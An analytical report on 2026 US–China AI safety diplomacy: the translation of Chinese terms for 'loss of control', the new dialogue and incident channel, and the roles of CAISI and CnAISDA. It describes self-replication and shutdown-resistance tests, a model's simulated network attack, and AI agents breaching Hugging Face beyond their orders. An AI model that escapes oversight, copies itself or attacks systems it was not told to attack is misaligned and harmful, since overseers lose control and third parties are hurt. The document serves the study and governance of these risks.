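| 失控 | shīkòng | lose + control | out of control, loss of control |
| 可控 | kěkòng | can + control | controllable |
| 安全可控 | ānquán kěkòng | 安全 and 可控 together | secure (or safe) and controllable |
| 自主可控 | zìzhǔ kěkòng | self-governing + can control | independent and controllable |

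English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection from accidents and "security" for protection from attackers. A model deleting a hospital's records by mistake is a safety failure, while a spy stealing the model's weights is a security failure. The Chinese word 安全 covers both. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has an English translation of a draft Chinese AI law in which the translator explains having chosen between the two words case by case. The distinction disappears in translation from English into Chinese. Xiao wrote in English in September 2026 about "the importance of AI safety and security", and the Chinese version from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) uses only 安全.

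安全, the Chinese word used to translate "safety", also appears in the word for cybersecurity (网络安全) and in the name of the Ministry of State Security (国家安全部). If Washington proposes talks on "AI safety", Chinese officials who usually work on keeping out hackers and foreign spies may read 安全 in the translation and reasonably assume that the talks concern their work.

可控 ("controllable") doesn't specify who controls what. In version 2.0 of its framework, the standards committee TC260 recommended filters on a model's inputs and outputs, partly to keep generated content 可控. At the Politburo session in April 2025, Xi called for AI chips and basic software to be 自主可控, which DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert commentary, translates as "independent/indigenous and controllable". The concern there is dependence on foreign technology, so a Chinese model running on Chinese chips could meet that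 standard even if it disabled its own shutdown script.

安全可控 ("secure and controllable") also often means freedom from foreign dependence. Kimmel, a former American diplomat who works on AI safety, points out that officials who call for "secure and controllable" technology may want to protect users, or to protect domestic technology and national security from foreign threats. Xi used the phrase in his July 2026 speech in Shanghai, which Americans have interpreted in two ways that the text can support. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an institute that wants an international halt to building superintelligence, presents the speech as a warning that AI could escape human control, and quotes Xi's call to "forestall loss of control". Kimmel cites the same speech as an example of terms that Beijing might define in its own way.

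Even "human control" has more than one Chinese equivalent. At the White House in September, Xi called for humans to keep 管控 (guǎnkòng) of AI technology, according to the Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik. The word combines management with control, and Chinese officials also use it for handling disputes and regulating industries. A government that supervises every company selling AI could claim 管控 of the technology even if engineers couldn't stop a particular agent.

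### What 失控 can refer to

The Chinese have many definitions of loss of control, according to Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom the Center for American Progress credits with the observation. Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, found no established definition of the term as applied to AI while writing the entry on 失控 (loss of control) in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Li's entry shows three uses of the word in Chinese policy writing, and it has another in everyday speech.

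- Escape from human oversight. TC260's scenario of an AI that replicates itself and competes with people for power belongs here. This is the closest to what American safety researchers mean.
- Malfunction. A 2025 white paper on AI agents, which Li quotes, describes "behavioural" 失控, in which an agent leaves its preset course with unpredictable physical results. A warehouse robot that drives into a wall might qualify.
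- Runaway spread. TC260 also writes of 失控 over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. In this case the model may do exactly what its user asks, and the danger is that the user is a terrorist.
- Social disorder. Chinese speakers use 失控 of riots, epidemics and prices as readily as of machines. An official could apply it to unrest caused by AI-generated rumours, even if every system involved worked as designed.

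In March 2026 a Chinese Defence Ministry spokesperson used similar language about weapons, saying that weapon systems must stay under human control to avoid "technological runaway" (Xinhua, *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications*, 2026). The spokesperson was answering a question about American military demands for unrestricted use of AI, so the worry was at least partly about what people would choose to hand over to machines.

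The different meanings of 失控 call for different evidence. Replication and shutdown tests address escape, reliability trials address malfunction, and questions about making weapons address spread. No laboratory test would reveal much about social disorder. A Chinese institute could honestly report that a model had passed its 失控 tests after checking only whether it refused to explain nerve agents. An American official who read "loss-of-control tests" in the translation would misunderstand what the institute had found.

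### One sentence, two translations

Version 2.0 of TC260's framework has a sentence that uses three of these words. It asks for the technology to develop in a way that is 安全, 可靠 (kěkào, reliable) and 可控, and ends by asking that AI always remain under human control. In between comes 严防威胁人类生存发展的失控风险. Piece by piece, this is "strictly guard against", "threaten", "human survival and development", 失控 and "risk". Chinese puts 失控 directly in front of "risk" without showing how the two are related, so it could be a risk *of* losing control or a risk that *is* out of control. Two translations are therefore possible:

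- "Develop the technology safely, reliably and controllably, and guard strictly against the risk of losing control of AI, which threatens human survival and development."
- "Develop the technology securely, reliably and controllably, and guard strictly against uncontrolled risks that threaten human survival and development."

If China accepted a commitment on "the risk of losing control of AI", it would have to test whether people can interrupt a model and switch it off, and whether the model can copy itself beyond their reach. A commitment on "uncontrolled risks" would let China choose among any grave dangers that nobody is managing properly. For example, it could test models for weapons knowledge and look for backdoors in foreign software without ever trying to switch a model off.

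The ending about human control supports the reading "the risk of losing control of AI". But Tsinghua CISS's own English version uses "uncontrolled risks", so an American negotiator couldn't dismiss that wording as a mistake.

The same framework has a more awkward mismatch in a sentence about testing. Tsinghua CISS's English version says that developers "will be required" to test regularly for a potential risk of loss of control. The Chinese says 开发者定期进行测试, literally "developers regularly carry out tests", with no word for "required". Chinese policy texts often leave out such words when giving instructions, so the translation is defensible, but "required" may be too strong for a voluntary framework.

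The Chinese text also refers to 技术失控, or "technology out of control", where the English has only "loss of control". The passage is about preventing the misuse of AI for weapons, so the tests could concern the technology reaching the wrong people. Someone relying on the English might think China had already ordered the tests a shared assessment would need, which are tests of whether AI can escape human control.

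### English is unsettled too

The US and Britain both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American institute became CAISI in June. The Chinese translation of the British name could stay the same, because 安全 means both "safety" and "security". The English name of China's counterpart, CnAISDA, puts safety before development, but the Chinese name that the Carnegie Endowment gives, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts development before 安全 and calls the body a research network.

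American experts also define some risks in ways that would surprise other Americans. Writers on AI usually reserve "existential risk" for human extinction or a similarly irreversible catastrophe. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) sets the threshold at permanent harm to 20% of the world's population, or the immediate loss of half the world's infrastructure or livable environment. The same experts define an "out of control AI-powered military crisis" to include a government deliberately using an AI weapon without being able to predict how its rival will react. A crisis may therefore fit the definition even if the weapon works as intended.

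The largest change came after the September summit, when the White House announced that the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", or SI, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, asked about the term on 26 September, said that China attached importance to the American position and respected the choice. The spokesperson did not confirm any agreement on the wording, and the Chinese text of the answer kept using 人工智能, the ordinary word for artificial intelligence.

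Some Chinese-language media also distanced themselves from the term "super intelligence". In November, 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), a report from the broadcaster Phoenix TV, put 超级智能 ("super intelligence") in quotation marks in covering a speech by Bessent. American journalists hadn't adopted the term either, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) used "AI" for what the White House called a channel for "SI incidents".

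The label matters because "superintelligence" normally means AI far more capable than people. An official who read "SI incident" that way might not report a rogue coding agent, while one who followed the White House's usage would report it if it was serious enough. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) called superintelligence a contentious and often vague idea. Another argued that Chinese AI still takes much of its vocabulary from Silicon Valley, so Chinese writers can inherit the vagueness of English terms.

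### What the glossaries achieved

Brookings and Tsinghua CISS have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, with 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS. Participants found early on that the lack of shared definitions limited how precisely they understood each other, according to a speaker at an event held by Brookings (2025). The two teams published their first glossaries in August 2024, nearly five years after the dialogue began. These covered mostly military terms, and Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) opens with weapons.

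The teams turned to risk terms later, at a meeting in Munich in February 2025, where they proposed 20 and each defined nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). They did not take up "loss of control" until the following winter. Each side wrote its own definition because the aim was to show what each meant rather than to agree on one meaning.

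The American experts at Brookings define loss of control as a situation in which people can't direct or oversee an AI system. They name misalignment, deception, self-improvement and self-replication as possible causes. Li's definition for Tsinghua CISS covers cases where people can't effectively supervise and intervene, which is close to the American version, but it also covers cases where the system fails to operate according to the goals people intended. This second condition makes the Chinese definition much broader. If a coding agent deletes the wrong database and an engineer stops it a minute later, control has been lost under Li's definition but probably not under the American one.

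Li also borrows two tests from international law for deciding when a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" means funding, training or equipping the group and also organising, coordinating or planning its military actions. "Effective control" requires direct orders for the particular acts. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI arguably had overall control of its agents, since it had trained them and set up the exercise, but it did not have effective control because it never ordered the attack. The distinction is familiar to lawyers in both countries, although neither test depends on whether anyone could have stopped the agents.

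The glossaries have made such differences visible, but officials don't have to follow them. The American one has no entry for "evaluation" or "elicitation", terms that a testing protocol would need. Careful bilingual work can also introduce errors. Tsinghua CISS's English text describes terrorists gaining weapons knowledge "without insufficient management", which reverses the meaning of the Chinese. A 2026 paper from Tsinghua CISS still lists a dialogue on terminology among the steps the two countries could take.

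Nuclear experts had also tried shared glossaries. In 2008, a committee of the US National Academies and the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control published an English–Chinese glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms. The two groups had been meeting for about 20 years. In 2015, the five recognised nuclear powers published a glossary of more than 200 terms in English, Chinese, French and Russian. China led the working group, which took about three years.

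These glossaries could draw on decades of treaties and technical standards, and many of their terms refer to things that a laboratory can measure. For example, "highly enriched uranium" means uranium containing at least 20% uranium-235 in both Chinese and English. Broader strategic terms have been harder to agree on, and Brookings' experts still saw a need to define "strategic stability" in 2025. A shared vocabulary also did not lead China into arms control with the United States. Kimmel judges that China now appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating from a weaker position.

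### Would a measurable task avoid the problem?

The uranium example suggests defining AI risks by tasks rather than by terms such as 失控. Evaluators could give a model access to two servers and check whether, within two hours, a copy of its weights is running on the second and answering questions. To test shutdown, they could send a stop command and check whether the process is still running a minute later. An American and a Chinese engineer could agree on both results without discussing what "control" means.

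This works well for replication and for some kinds of resistance to shutdown. It is less useful for deception, because an evaluator has to judge whether a model hid an ability or merely failed. The test's instructions also need translating. If a prompt tells a model to keep a system 安全, the English version must say "safe" or "secure", and that choice may change how the model behaves. Evaluators could run the test in both languages and report both scores, to at least show how much the wording mattered.

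A task can't settle which risks deserve a test, or what a government should do about a bad score. People who share a language can disagree about these questions too, as researchers at Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory did over the red line on replication. The Center for American Progress recommends starting with a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" and widening it later. A short list of tasks would be one way to do that, as long as nobody took a good result as proof that a model was safe in every other sense.

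Officials may soon face this problem. According to 凤凰网's Chinese account of his November speech, Bessent hoped the two countries would exchange model-testing 规范 (guīfàn), which can mean norms, standards or technical specifications. Exchanging norms might produce a page of principles full of terms like 安全 and 可控, while exchanging specifications would give each side's engineers the prompts, tools and scoring rules to run the same test.

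## What have the two governments agreed so far?

The United States and China have agreed to hold official talks on AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. American officials say that Trump and Xi also agreed in November 2026 to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither government has announced an agreement to test models jointly or to accept the other's test results. The closest official step towards a shared assessment came on 10 November, when Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. The two governments publish separate accounts of their meetings, which often differ.

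### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to the idea near San Francisco the previous November. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that the talks produced no joint statement, project or rules. In their own summaries of the meeting, the US government called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese government called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry, such as export controls on chips.

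The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, and the agencies that regulate technology only supported it. Geopolitechs infers that Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk, while Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship. Diplomats can agree to keep talking, but they would have trouble agreeing on how to test a model. China also wanted the United Nations to have the central role in shaping global rules, which the United States did not endorse.

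The governments later agreed to hold a second round, but Biden left office in January 2025 before it took place. The Trump administration showed little interest in restarting the talks, and negotiations about AI focused on chips and computing power, mainly the chip controls that China had complained about in Geneva.

At a summit in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

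### Beijing, May 2026

Official talks on AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced a dialogue by then. Its 17 May fact sheet presented the summit as a set of deals for American workers, farmers and industry.

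The US side confirmed this in television interviews. Bessent told CNBC that the "two A.I. superpowers" would start talking and set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump told Fox News that he had discussed guardrails with Xi and wanted some, but that agreeing on them was hard while the two countries were competing.

Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found a "mutually useful ambiguity" in the readouts of the summit as a whole, with Washington promoting deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. The status of the AI dialogue was also ambiguous, because China treated it as settled while Trump described it as something the leaders had discussed.

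The plans became firmer over the summer. Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning an AI dialogue, and that frontier model risks and intellectual property protection were likely to lead the agenda in Washington that September (Asia Times, 2026). *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argued earlier in July that safety talks would give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

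### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, a few days before Xi's state visit. Relations over AI were poor at the time. On 8 September, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to take the output of American models and use it for their own models. China called the accusation groundless.

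*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Bessent told reporters after the meeting that the two countries now had an AI dialogue, which might meet again in about two months. He also said that the United States had proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered the subject in one sentence and did not mention the proposal.

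China's commerce ministry later described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Talks on AI had therefore moved from the diplomats and security officials who handled them in 2024 to the negotiators who handle tariffs. This helps because the trade talks were already in their eighth round and the people leading them had direct access to both presidents. But it also makes it easier for either side to use cooperation on AI safety as a bargaining chip, or for a tariff dispute to delay that cooperation.

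The firmest agreement so far came at the end of the state visit, when both governments announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The White House published its fact sheet late on 25 September, and China's State Council, or cabinet, released its own statement the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both, which are nearly identical.

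The American text calls the subject "super intelligence" and says the next exchange will occur *by* November, while the Chinese text calls it AI and says *in* November. Apart from these small differences, the wording matches, which suggests that officials negotiated the passage together. That makes it better evidence of a real agreement than anything either side said alone. But the passage commits the two governments to very little, because they can exchange views on risks without showing each other any test results.

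The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, but both could be needed at once. For example, if a runaway American model attacked a Chinese power grid, Chinese commanders might think the United States had ordered it.

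Xinhua's Japanese service reported that on 28 September Guo said China was willing to keep talking through the new dialogue, but again called for the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. The Trump administration has firmly rejected global governance of AI, so the disagreement from Geneva remains. It need not prevent two institutes from comparing tests, unless China insists on including other countries.

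### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the SI Dialogue's purpose in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to share "best practices" for testing advanced models "before their release" and for keeping people in charge of the technology.

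This would be an exchange of methods, the loosest of the four degrees of sharing. But for a replication test, sharing "best practices" could mean that the Americans hand over the full task, with its tools and scoring rules, or only general advice to run the test many times and try different prompts. A Chinese institute could repeat the test if it had the full task, but would learn little from the general advice.

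Testing models "before their release" suits the leading Chinese models, since most are open-weight and their developers can't recall them afterward. But an exchange limited to release testing could leave out models that a company uses only internally, such as the main model behind the Hugging Face attack.

Bessent was describing what he expected, and China has been less specific. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a news flash on the September agreement, does not mention an exchange on testing, and neither does the agency's account of the next Trump–Xi meeting. Until a Chinese official confirms the exchange, it is best seen as an American proposal that China may or may not have accepted.

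### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua's Chinese account, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump named farm products, energy and "super intelligence" as areas for more cooperation. The account uses Trump's preferred term when reporting his remarks, rather than the ordinary Chinese word for AI that it uses when reporting Xi's.

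The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, as Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) also reports. The plan might include AI, but the Chinese account doesn't say so, and it doesn't mention the AI dialogue, the incident channel or military decisions.

American officials described much more specific results the next day. Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed to draw up safety rules for AI together, as Sputnik's Chinese service reported.

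Trump's remark goes well beyond the September texts, and it is hard to reconcile with his position in Shenzhen, where he had opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He may have meant rules between the two countries only. The remark is weak evidence that anyone has started writing rules, because he made it while praising his trip as one of the most successful in American history, and the Chinese account contains nothing similar.

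The military agreement is also less clear than it appears, because Bessent described it in two ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. If a commander ordered an offensive using drones that choose their own targets, the offensive would satisfy the second version because a human launched it, but each strike might break the first. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the commitment would work.

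Even in its narrower form, the agreement would extend the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to other military operations. It would do little to help assess loss of control, because a promise not to give a model certain authority doesn't establish whether the model can act beyond the authority people gave it.

Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect the military agreement. In the same interview, he argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

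### How the incident channel would work

The governments have not published a definition of an incident. In September, Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security. By November, he was speaking of prompt warnings about serious incidents involving either side's models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

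The difference could decide whether a government sends a warning at all. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, officials might have seen the break-in as a crime against a company rather than a threat to national security. They could more easily have classified it as a serious incident involving an American model. China might have wanted to know in either case, because agents that had reached one company's servers could also have reached servers in China.

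Besides a definition, the governments would need to know what had happened. They cannot warn each other about an incident that no company has reported to them, and OpenAI itself was slow to connect its models to the attack. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, considered private-sector involvement a key missing element. He thought a notification system was an easily achievable way to build confidence, but questioned whether the two countries would use it effectively.

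It is also unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes pointed out on 17 November. The two countries have had trouble with direct lines before. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that designated contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. He argued that the two sides could set these up without first trusting each other, as long as they recognised that both are vulnerable.

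The most detailed public list of open questions comes from *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published in early October by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. It says the two sides need to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to include and what happens if someone fails to report. It also argues that without notifications there would be no record of cases, and so no way to work out how the risks develop.

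If each government used the channel to report every case in which a model broke out of a test environment, they would gradually build a common body of evidence from real events for shared assessment. The reports would need to describe the model's task, its access and the safeguards that failed. A message saying only that an incident was under control might calm the other side, but it would not help engineers in either country improve their tests.

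### The November session and the Miami summit

Loss of control may be on the SI Dialogue's agenda, although the published September passages refer only to "risks and benefits". The best indication comes from Yuyuan Tantian. Citing a person on the Chinese side of the negotiations, it reported that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The first topic it suggested was a common way to classify AI risks, including which model behaviours count as severe loss of control. Its list of topics is a plausible outline of what Chinese negotiators wanted to discuss, but neither government has published it as an agenda.

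It is unclear whether the November session took place or who attended. On 8 October, a journalist asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would take part. Beijing Daily reported that she told the journalist to ask the responsible Chinese department. Her answer suggests that the foreign ministry no longer led the talks as it had in 2024. The session was still due on 17 November. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so officials may have discussed AI there instead of in a separate session.

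Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026). AsiaOne reports that tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce appear to depend on that meeting. Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, which makes a commitment by the whole group unlikely. The two presidents could still announce a bilateral step, such as a definition of an AI incident or a first exchange of testing methods.

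## Which institutions could do the assessing?

CAISI is the most likely American participant in a shared assessment because it already tests frontier models from both countries. CnAISDA, which presents itself as China's equivalent, is a network that doesn't test models, so one of its members, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory, would probably do the work in China. None of these bodies can stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. CAISI lost two directors in 2026 and moved closer to the White House, which may make it more influential but less independent.

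| | CAISI | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Government centre in the Commerce Department | Coalition of existing institutions with unclear formal ties to the government |
| Staff and money | Small staff; $10 million a year | Draws on its members; office address at Tsinghua University |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with five American developers; can download Chinese open-weight models | Good relations with Chinese developers, but apparently no testers embedded with them |
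| Runs tests itself | Yes | No, though several members do |
| Authority over releases | None | None |
| Access to leaders | Senior officials report to two White House officials | Leading figures have long-standing government connections |

### CAISI's changes of name and director

The Biden administration created CAISI under the name US AI Safety Institute. Under its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, it reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, according to Digital Watch's *US AI Safety Institute director steps down amid uncertainty*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025. In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The September order on "super intelligence" renamed it again, to CAISSI.

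Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September talks, describes CAISI as the US government's largest pool of expertise in testing frontier models. Its budget is small for that role. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, while the systems CAISI evaluates can cost billions to train.

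In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Asia Society attributes this to his earlier work as a researcher at Anthropic, which was in dispute with the Pentagon and with David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. The Commerce Department replaced him with Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became CAISI's acting director. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the department had not done so by early November. A Chinese institute that opened negotiations with CAISI in mid-April would have been dealing with the center's third director by the end of July.

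Control of CAISI has shifted too. Around April, Lutnick invited Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to help manage it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the same two men. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

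Critics of the new arrangement told ABC News that the administration might alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought CAISI might gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could be right. CAISI's officials could quickly learn what the president would accept in an agreement with China, but Chinese officials would have more reason to suspect that politicians had approved CAISI's results.

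### The pause in publishing

In June 2026, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out that month's executive order. On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd urged Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish its research, in a letter released by his office (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In November, ABC News was still reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its evaluations.

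The pause was partial, as NIST lists assessments of two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, that came out after the order to stop. CAISI has also published guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, and a draft guide to measuring "uplift", or how much AI adds to what people could do without it. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

Chinese evaluators can read both guides, so some American methods are reaching them without any agreement. The incident guidance is especially relevant because several of the 2026 break-ins happened during evaluations. But NIST's list includes no assessment of an American model from the same months, so outsiders can see CAISI's findings about Chinese models but not its findings about American ones.

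### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

According to Longterm Wiki, CAISI's first major evaluation of Chinese models compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with leading American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. NIST warned that their security weaknesses and censorship might endanger app developers, consumers and American national security.

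A government can reasonably warn about weak security, but cost and adoption are commercial matters, and low adoption doesn't make a product less safe. CAISI presented its findings on all three together, which made it easy for a Chinese developer to dismiss the whole evaluation as advertising for American companies.

Later evaluations were more favourable in some respects. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that Moonshot's model was the most capable from a Chinese company when it came out in November 2025. In April 2026, CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. It also compared the model's costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model it had found. DeepSeek was more cost-efficient on five of seven benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*,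 and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive depending on the task. CAISI would probably have left out this result if it only wanted to promote American products.

CAISI tested Kimi K3 jointly with UK AISI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model was well behind the leading American models at offensive hacking but better than Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Its safeguards didn't stop it from developing attacks. In a second test, the evaluators gave Kimi K3 a foothold in a deliberately vulnerable simulation of a company's network and asked it to carry out a 32-step attack. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

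As in the Fudan trials, ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. At 95% confidence, the rate could lie anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The attack also involved no copying, so the result is only indirect evidence about replication.

### Can CAISI criticise Chinese models and work with their evaluators?

CAISI's mandate gives China grounds for suspicion. According to NIST, the centre must assess "adversary" systems and the state of international competition. It must also guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether CAISI would accept a common test that made American models look worse.

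Asia Society considers CAISI indispensable for serious talks about evaluation but awkward as a formal diplomatic partner, because its expertise is tied to sometimes politicised American assessments of Chinese companies. It adds that close cooperation between Washington and American developers can reinforce a belief in Beijing that those developers are becoming part of the national security state. CAISI's testing agreements are an example of such cooperation, but they are also the reason CAISI is worth working with.

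Publishing criticism need not rule out a partnership. METR sharply criticised Anthropic's risk report after Anthropic gave METR access to the internal version. Chinese organisations also test American models. Concordia AI's monitoring platform covers OpenAI and Anthropic, and Fudan's first replication experiment used a Meta model.

The unequal publication is a bigger obstacle. CAISI could reduce it by running the same replication test on an American and a Chinese model, then publishing both scores and the method, without comparing the models' prices or popularity. Chinese engineers could repeat the test on the Chinese model and check whether they get the same score.

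CAISI's reputation matters more for mutual recognition than for an exchange of methods. In an exchange, a Chinese engineer can judge a test by reading it, whoever wrote it. Under mutual recognition, China would have to accept CAISI's findings on American models that no Chinese evaluator had examined. CAISI is a plausible partner for an exchange, but its mandate and its new ties to the White House make mutual recognition hard to imagine for now.

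CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, while the June order put the NSA in charge of deciding which models cross a classified cyber threshold. American officials could therefore let CAISI discuss its own tests without disclosing the classified ones.

### CnAISDA, a network without a laboratory

CnAISDA appeared in public in February 2025, on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. Its members include Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), a think tank under the industry ministry. The best-known people behind it are Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science; and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who advises the State Council.

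Singer and colleagues found in 2025 that CnAISDA mainly represented China in international discussions of AI and advised the government. They suggest that Beijing might prefer a network to a testing agency because it doesn't have to choose a winner among institutions that compete for influence, and it can take part in talks abroad without imposing safety requirements on Chinese developers. Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations.

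CnAISDA's leaders say they have the government's support. Singer and colleagues found this credible but could not determine CnAISDA's exact relationship to the government. An American official therefore can't tell whether a promise from CnAISDA would bind anyone. If CAISI questioned a replication score, CnAISDA would have to refer the question to whichever member had run the test, which might need a ministry's permission to answer.

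Asia Society found that CnAISDA still wasn't testing models by mid-2026 and that American officials, including CAISI's, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community. It hopes the official dialogue will lead Beijing to concentrate testing in a few of CnAISDA's members and give them more power. This would be more useful to the United States than turning CnAISDA itself into a laboratory, because those members already have evaluators and equipment.

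### The expertise–authority gap

Asia Society argues that both countries have an "expertise-authority gap". The people who know most about testing frontier models usually can't act on what they find, and the officials who could act lack the skill to test. Without institutions that combine expertise and authority, it argues, an endorsement from Trump and Xi "produces a channel rather than a process".

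Suppose CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory ran the same test and found that a model could copy itself onto a protected server. CAISI could warn the developer and the White House but could not block the model's release. The Commerce Department might be able to block it with export controls, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. Treasury Secretary Bessent would probably have to raise the matter with China, although his department has not traditionally worked on AI policy and his staff is small.

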